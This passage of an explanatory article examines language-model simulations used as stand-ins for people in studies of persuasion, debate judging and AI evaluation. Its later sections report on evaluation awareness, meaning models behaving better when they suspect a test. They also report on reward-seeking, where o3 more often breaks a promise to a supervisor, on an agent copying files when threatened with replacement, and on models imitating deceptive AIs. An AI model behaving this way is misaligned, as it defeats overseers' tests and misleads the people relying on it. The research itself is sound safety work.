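Reproducing only the first row would be a weak test, since a simulator that always overreacts to arguments could pass it by luck. The third row is a harder test. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words and delayed its replies by 92 seconds, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than the debaters. A language model playing the listener doesn't wait for replies or get tired of reading, so these limits may affect it quite differently. Decay over time is another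 useful test. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

The covert chatbot had little effect partly because the topic seldom came up. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered basic income. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and by the end 60% of the covert group had encountered the topic. On the researchers' full scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation's effect was 0.36. If the covert instruction affected only people who encountered the topic, its average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06. That is about a sixth of the open conversation's effect, so the brief mentions also seem to have been less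 persuasive.

A simulation that starts partway through a persuasive conversation can't estimate the effect of covert persuasion, which also depends on how often people raise a relevant topic and whether they pursue it. Drift could easily distort the simulated behavior. If the chatbot mentions basic income, the model may simulate someone who is interested in economic policy and asks to hear more, which would exaggerate the effect.

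### Simulated targets of persuasion

For a single conversation, the causal question is how much the same person's opinion would change with one message rather than another. The simulated person's openness to other views is the trait most likely to vary with the message. In the training text, people who receive long, patient arguments have often asked to hear them, so such an argument may lead the model to simulate an open-minded listener and overstate the argument's effect. An insulting message may lead the model to simulate a stubborn listener and understate the message's effect, because insults often appear in quarrels where nobody changes their mind.

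In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested eight models on data from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change it. They selected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that changed the poster's mind and one that didn't. They prompted each model to play the poster and answer whether each reply would change their view. Agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

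The models also erred in different directions. By design, half of the replies had changed someone's mind, but the error rates imply that GLM-4.7 accepted only about 33% of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%. The models responded less than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. A comparison between an emotional message and an expert's message could therefore be wrong even if a model's average receptiveness were right. Some of the disagreement may come from the data, since posters don't necessarily mark every reply that affects them.

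In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tracked people's beliefs after each message from a persuasive chatbot and built simulated targets for the same kind of conversation. They then tried a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. An ordinary language model playing the target changed its stated belief an average of 7.6 points out of 100 more in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, repetition moved its agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5's arguments had almost no effect.

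The simulated target also affected how the persuaders ranked. When the target was the ordinary language model, the repetitive persuader came second out of six, ahead of four advanced models. When the target updated a network of linked beliefs by explicit rules, the repetitive persuader came last. A developer who used the first target to decide which model was dangerously persuasive could pick the wrong one. The network's behaviour is more sensible, but Moore and colleagues didn't try the repetitive persuader on people. When they compared the simulated targets with the beliefs of particular people, the network's error was only slightly smaller than the language model's.

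Simulations may sometimes rank effects more reliably than they predict effect sizes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that simulated voters were easier to persuade than real ones, but that the pattern across persuading models was similar. GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments were also more reliable for the ranking of effects than for their size.

Safety researchers often want to know whether a protective measure works. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a short training exercise in which people played the part of a language model reduced the odds of successful persuasion by 42%, although the result was barely statistically significant. A simulation could exaggerate both benefits. A warning in the prompt may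 lead the model to simulate someone who was already suspicious, but researchers want to know how a warning changes someone who wasn't.

Personalised messages pose a similar problem. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting human studies, one of which found a clear benefit from tailoring messages and another only a small one. A simulated person is often a handful of stated facts, and a tailored message refers to exactly those facts. The message could therefore seem much more persuasive in simulation than it would be to a real person with many other concerns.

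### Judges of AI debates

Debate is a proposed method of supervision in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Its proponents hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend, so that a judge can supervise systems that know more than the judge does. The causal question is how much debate improves human judges' accuracy, often compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong.

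Expertise is the trait most likely to drift here. A technical debate may lead the model to simulate a well-informed judge, which would overstate the benefit of debate. The model's own knowledge has the opposite effect, because a judge who already knows the answer gains little from a debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the same debates with human and AI judges. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the people began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that these aircraft never existed. To copy this, the researchers instructed the models to hold either the true or the false belief.

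| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no stated belief | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, stated belief | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2, stated belief | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o, stated belief | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated belief | 50.3% | 60.1% |

A researcher who used Claude Sonnet 4 in place of people would have concluded that debate doesn't help. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researcher would have found a benefit of about 10 points instead of the 16 found with people. The 16-point figure is uncertain, since the percentages imply a group of only 92 people.

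Telling the models what to believe removed their head start but created another difference. When told to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards. With the true belief, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93%. It may have treated the belief as part of a role to keep up, whereas the experiment needed a judge who held the belief but could abandon it.

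An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), simulated individual judges. The researchers recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them assess factual claims. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each person's demographic details and beliefs, and the model reached 78.5% accuracy.

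This looks like a success if the aim is to find a good AI judge, but as a simulation of people it is 8 points too high. The simulated judges also made different mistakes. They agreed with the people they were copying on 66% of the debates. Two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5% whose mistakes were unrelated would agree about 61% of the time:

0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215 ≈ 0.61

Describing the person didn't help either, since GPT-4o agreed with people on 68% of the debates without any description. This is a serious limitation for research on supervision, where researchers need to know whether an AI system could exploit people's mistakes.

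No simple correction would work for all simulated judges. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found that some models agree with people about the quality of debate speeches as well as people agree with one another, but that strong models give lower scores than people do. In customer service, by contrast, GPT-5.1 rated the experience too highly.

These objections don't apply when a model is the actual judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies weaker models that supervise stronger ones. In that setting, researchers want to know the weaker model's accuracy, and they can measure it directly. Its known biases, such as a preference for longer answers, are real weaknesses of the system being studied. If the model is a substitute for people, that preference may distort the estimated effect of any change that makes the arguments longer.

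### When an experiment would be unethical

The case for simulation is strongest when researchers can't ethically expose people to the treatment. Nobody should randomly assign people in a mental health crisis to a harsher chatbot, or encourage someone's delusions to see how far they go. But a developer still has to decide whether to release a system that might treat people this way. Simulated conversations can reveal dangerous replies before anyone receives them, and clinicians can judge whether the simulated user's messages are realistic and how harmful the replies could be.

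Researchers can test more on people than one might expect. Ethics boards at Yale and Columbia reviewed the eight-week study of covert persuasion and deemed it exempt. It concerned an economic policy that few people feel strongly about, and the donation experiment raised money for a children's charity. Researchers can also randomise a protection instead of a harm, for example by adding a warning for half of the users while keeping existing safeguards for everyone. Simulators can be checked against the results of such studies, but one that correctly predicts opinions about basic income may still be wrong about a person in crisis.

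A simulated effect isn't more accurate just because researchers have no ethical alternative to simulation, and they also lack human outcomes with which to correct it. Vulnerable people may be especially hard to simulate, because personas written by language models rarely mention hardship.

A developer can allow for this by treating increases and decreases in simulated harm differently. If harm rises after a change, the developer has good reason to delay the release and read the conversations, even if the size of the increase is unreliable. A fall doesn't justify removing other safeguards, because the blunt assistant in the example would have produced the same result.

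## Tests of AI systems and forecasts conditioned on a scenario

When researchers are studying a language model itself, changing its prompt is a real intervention, and any systematic difference between its answers to two prompts is an effect of the prompt. If the model is playing a patient, changing the prompt still does nothing to any actual patient.

Results from test prompts may not hold in deployment, meaning ordinary use by real people. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an AI agent is more likely to copy confidential files when it is told that its company plans to replace it, and writes one scenario with this threat and one without. The threat also makes the scenario more dramatic, which may make it look more like a test to the model. If the model behaves better when a scenario looks like a test, the comparison mixes the effect of the threat with the effect of looking like a test.

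### How suspicion can reverse a comparison

With invented figures, the result could look like this:

| | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Copies files if it expects a test | 1% | 2% |
| Copies files if it expects real use | 10% | 20% |
| Expects a test, in the test | 20% | 80% |
| Copies files in the test | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| Expects a test, in deployment | 0% | 0% |
| Copies files in deployment | 10% | 20% |

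The threat doubles the rate of copying whatever the agent expects. In the test, however, the threat appears to make the agent safer. With s for the scenario and b for the hidden belief about being tested,

P(Y | do(s)) = Σ_b P(b | s) P(Y | s, b)

With the threat, this gives 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056. Both test results correctly describe the agent in the test, and more runs wouldn't change them. The belief comes after the prompt and is one of the routes by which the prompt affects behaviour, so it isn't a confounder. It has different weights in the test and in deployment. If the agent were just as suspicious of real threats, the test would predict deployment correctly.

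"Belief" here is shorthand for whatever makes the model respond differently to test-like situations. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, stress that the problem doesn't depend on whether models are aware in any philosophical sense. They define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in deployment-like ones. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a safety limit of 10%. If the differential is −20 points, it schemes 25% of the time in deployment.

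They also prove that an average score can't reveal the differential. One model might always show a behaviour in test-like contexts and never in deployment-like ones, while another shows it half the time in both. In an equal mixture of contexts, both score 50%.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns against confusing three things a model can do: recognise a test, mention it, and behave differently because of it. There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work at Anthropic that found internal signs of this recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

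Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that models distinguish tests from real use. They used a probe, a simple formula that reads a distinction from a model's internal activity. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts that mentioned either a real user or an AI evaluator, then applied it to real chat messages and questions from an honesty benchmark. In all six models, at the best layer of the network, the probe ranked a random message and a random benchmark question correctly more than 70% of the time. The messages and questions also differ in subject and style, which may explain some of this result.

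At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty questions showed no sign that the model suspected a test, and the probe's score hardly predicted which answers did. A tester therefore can't remove the problem by discarding the runs in which a model says it is being tested.

Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found that adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that the effect of test awareness on safety behaviour varies between models, so it could also reverse a comparison between two models.

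Researchers disagree about how much it matters when a model says that it suspects a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which such statements had little effect on behaviour. Bharadwaj describes work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute which found that the statements made models look safer. The statement may often be a symptom of suspicion rather than the cause of the change in behaviour. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add more type hints, a kind of label in computer code, when a task looked like a test. After they removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, a 7-point gap between test-like and ordinary tasks remained. Because they had trained the gap in, the result shows that a model can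 adapt to a test without mentioning it, but not how common this is.

The problem has already affected at least one evaluation. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model's outputs so often included the claim that it was being tested.

### Changing one sentence at a time

A minimal pair consists of two prompts that differ in a single detail, such as the note in *Value Leakage*. Any systematic difference in the answers must come from that detail. But the model can infer more from a detail than its literal meaning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with GPT-5.5. A prompt revealed that the user and the grader, the automated process that scores answers, favored different styles of code. The model treated this contrast as a test and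 wrote the code in the user's style. Its choice is weak evidence of what it would do if it came across the same conflict unprompted.

A tester could combine the two kinds of change by sending the threat and no-threat scenarios both with and without a note about evaluation. If the note changes the effect of the threat, the result depends on whether the model believes it is being tested. However, a note can only reliably strengthen that belief, because a tester might also write "this is not a test". Adding realistic detail may not help much either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was.

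### Starting from real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use real conversations instead of invented scenarios. They take a ChatGPT conversation with an older model, delete everything after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. Both models then answer the same person at the same point in the conversation, and nobody has to simulate the user because a person wrote all the user's messages.

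Regenerating replies removed most of the clues that a conversation was a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. On this and two other measures of awareness, the rates for regenerated replies were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

The researchers used the method to predict how often GPT-5 models would misbehave after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of comparable cases. Predictions based on a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had failed were correct in 54%. Across 60 predictions, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but it was high partly because some misbehaviours are always much more common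 than others. For GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Most of the large errors came from differences between the artificial set-up and the real product. Using conversations with the older model would by itself have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

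Using older conversations could matter more after a bigger change to the model. Users respond to the model they have, so a model that asks more questions will get different follow-up messages, and a more capable one will attract new uses. Replacing a single reply can't show either effect. Very rare failures are also hard to find. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

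Agents are harder to test because their actions change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of those actions. When that model had the original records, a copy of the code and other aids, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook its results for the real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the aids, the judge did so 11.6% of the time. OpenAI adds that tests of long-running agents should match real tasks in length as well as in kind.

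### Training a belief into the model

If stating something in a prompt would reveal the test, researchers can train the model to believe it instead. Højmark and colleagues used this approach to study reward-seeking, in which a model does what it thinks its grader rewards rather than what its users or developers want. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers had to create a conflict between the rewarded behaviour and the intended one.

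They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that graders preferred a compact way of building lists in code and that users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI systems behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate a described behavior.

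In early trials, the researchers taught the model only one party's preference. These trials failed because the model inferred that other parties would share that preference. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style required by an invented EU law, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply. Giving the parties opposed preferences rules out this explanation.

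Let R be the share of answers that use a given style. The measure is

gap = logit R(grader wants it, users don't) − logit R(users want it, grader doesn't)

where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the grader's preference has more influence than the users'.

The researchers applied this method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and the invented law. The gaps among those three changed much less, so the later versions weren't just responding more strongly to any documents about preferences.

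In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with the gap calculated from the rounded percentages:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
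|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Someone who tested only the late version that expected a reward for honesty would have found it fairly trustworthy.

To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party. The method correctly identified that party in most tests, except with the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations. In a separate check, gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, shifted towards the grader's preferred list style by an average of 33 percentage points. A version that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted by an average of 86 points.

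The main result comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed more than the intended beliefs, and a model may show no gap because it did not absorb the documents. The method measures how strongly behaviour depends on a belief. To predict how a model will behave in deployment, a developer would also need to know how often it holds that belief there.

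### Why usage logs can mislead

Records of real use contain no artificial scenarios, but they reflect the decisions of the system that produced them. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, give the example of a router, a program that sends each query to one of several models. If the router sends harder queries to a larger model, query difficulty is a confounder. The larger model can then look worse in the logs even if it handles every kind of query better, just as the drug in the made-up hospital seemed to cause deaths because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases.

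Developers have an advantage over epidemiologists here, because the router is their own program and they can record everything it uses to make a decision. If they do, and each kind of query sometimes goes to each model, back-door adjustment gives the right answer. They could also route a small share of queries at random. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether what developers usually log is enough. When users choose a model themselves, their reasons may not be in the logs.

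Comparing logs from before and after a release has a similar weakness, because usage changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation.

### Forecasts that begin with success

Some researchers have proposed using language models to consult imaginary experts or read research from the future. The proposal grew out of the view that language models are simulators, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022. This view compares the model to a set of physical laws, and the people and AI systems it writes about to things that can happen under those laws. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, which analyses a strategy that janus proposed, describes such a model as returning worlds that satisfy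 a condition, weighted by the probability the model assigns them.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines the idea in detail. Its main example is a prompt that makes a model predict the results of successful research on AI safety. Hubinger and colleagues point out that conditioning on a later event also changes what the model infers about earlier ones. If someone finds buried treasure tomorrow, it was probably already there yesterday. Likewise, if a text announces that a problem has been solved, the problem was probably easier than it looked.

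Suppose a problem has a 10% chance of being easy. Of the teams working on such problems, 90% try a quick approach, which solves an easy problem half of the time and a hard one never. The other 10% try a thorough approach, which also solves an easy problem half of the time but solves a hard one 5% of the time. The chances of success are

P(solved | quick) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

P(solved | thorough) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095

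The thorough approach is nearly twice as likely to succeed. But if a user conditions on success, most of the samples describe the quick one:

P(quick | solved) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.095) ≈ 0.83

The problem was easy in 92% of these successful cases. A user who copied the approach in the most common success story would choose the worse approach. An agent asked for a high return can make the same mistake.

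A prompt may also lead the model to imitate a different source from the one the user has in mind, or to write fiction, a joke or a longer prompt. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added that the text was a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The attribution changed what the text claimed, but nothing suggests that the model had found a solution.

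Another possible author is an AI system. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by a great human player if it dates from 1990, and by a computer if it dates from 2022. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a prompt describing a brilliant solution could likewise lead a model to imitate a malicious AI trying to mislead its readers. Suppose people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem this year, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI that would fake a solution already exists. A fake is then ten times as likely as a human solution. This argument depends heavily on how the AI would behave. If only one in 100 such AIs would write this particular text, a human solution would be ten times as likely as a fake.

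### Proposed remedies

Hubinger and colleagues propose adding details that make unwanted explanations less likely. A prompt could include a date, a web address and several independent reviews, to rule out an April Fools' joke. It could describe a world where a disaster had destroyed the computer chip factories, making an AI author less plausible. Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data or train a model only on older text.

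Users could ask for modest progress, which doesn't require an unusual explanation, or divide a problem into parts and request each one separately. The researchers warn against feeding each answer into the next prompt, because a year's research appearing overnight is even harder to explain. They also consider asking for proofs that a computer can check, but object that few useful outputs take that form. When such a check is possible, it can establish that a proof is valid regardless of whom the model was imitating.

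A forecast can also affect what it predicts. If a model predicts that a share price will fall and investors sell because of it, the prediction may come true for that reason alone. One proposed remedy is to use a random number to determine whether anyone reads the forecast, and condition on nobody reading it. This resembles random assignment in a trial. But a model might assign a higher probability to someone having tampered with the random number than to it having come up by chance, so Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this approach.

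These remedies mostly concern who wrote the text and whether the forecast changes the outcome. Even with a trustworthy human author, a sample conditioned on success describes a case where the chosen approach worked. To compare approaches, a user has to specify the approach and leave the outcome open, so that the samples include failures. The forecast may still be confounded, for example if better-funded teams choose the thorough approach.

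### Simulators and today's assistants

Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with models trained only to predict text. They thought their account might also fit models with further training, but were unsure about reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also doubted that the models of the time made real predictions about the future. GPT-3.5 often classified news articles with future dates as inauthentic, so if asked for research from 2050, it might have written what a present-day author would imagine such research to be.

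Today's assistants get much more training after the prediction stage than earlier ones did. When asked for a solution, an assistant usually tries to solve the problem instead of guessing what a document that claims to solve it would say. A user can therefore ask which approach would work, without pretending that one already has. Training that rewards correct answers can also make a model better at solving problems than the people whose text it learned from, so it can give an excellent answer without imagining a brilliant author.

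The same training can create a different bias. The results of Højmark and colleagues suggest that an assistant's forecast could depend on what it predicts a grader would reward. Heidari and colleagues found that models already distinguished tests from real use by the end of the prediction stage, and did so more clearly with further training.

The older account still fits role-play fairly well. If a user tells an assistant that it is 2035 and that researchers have solved the problem, the assistant has to invent a history that leads to success, and it may be easiest to invent one in which the problem was easy.
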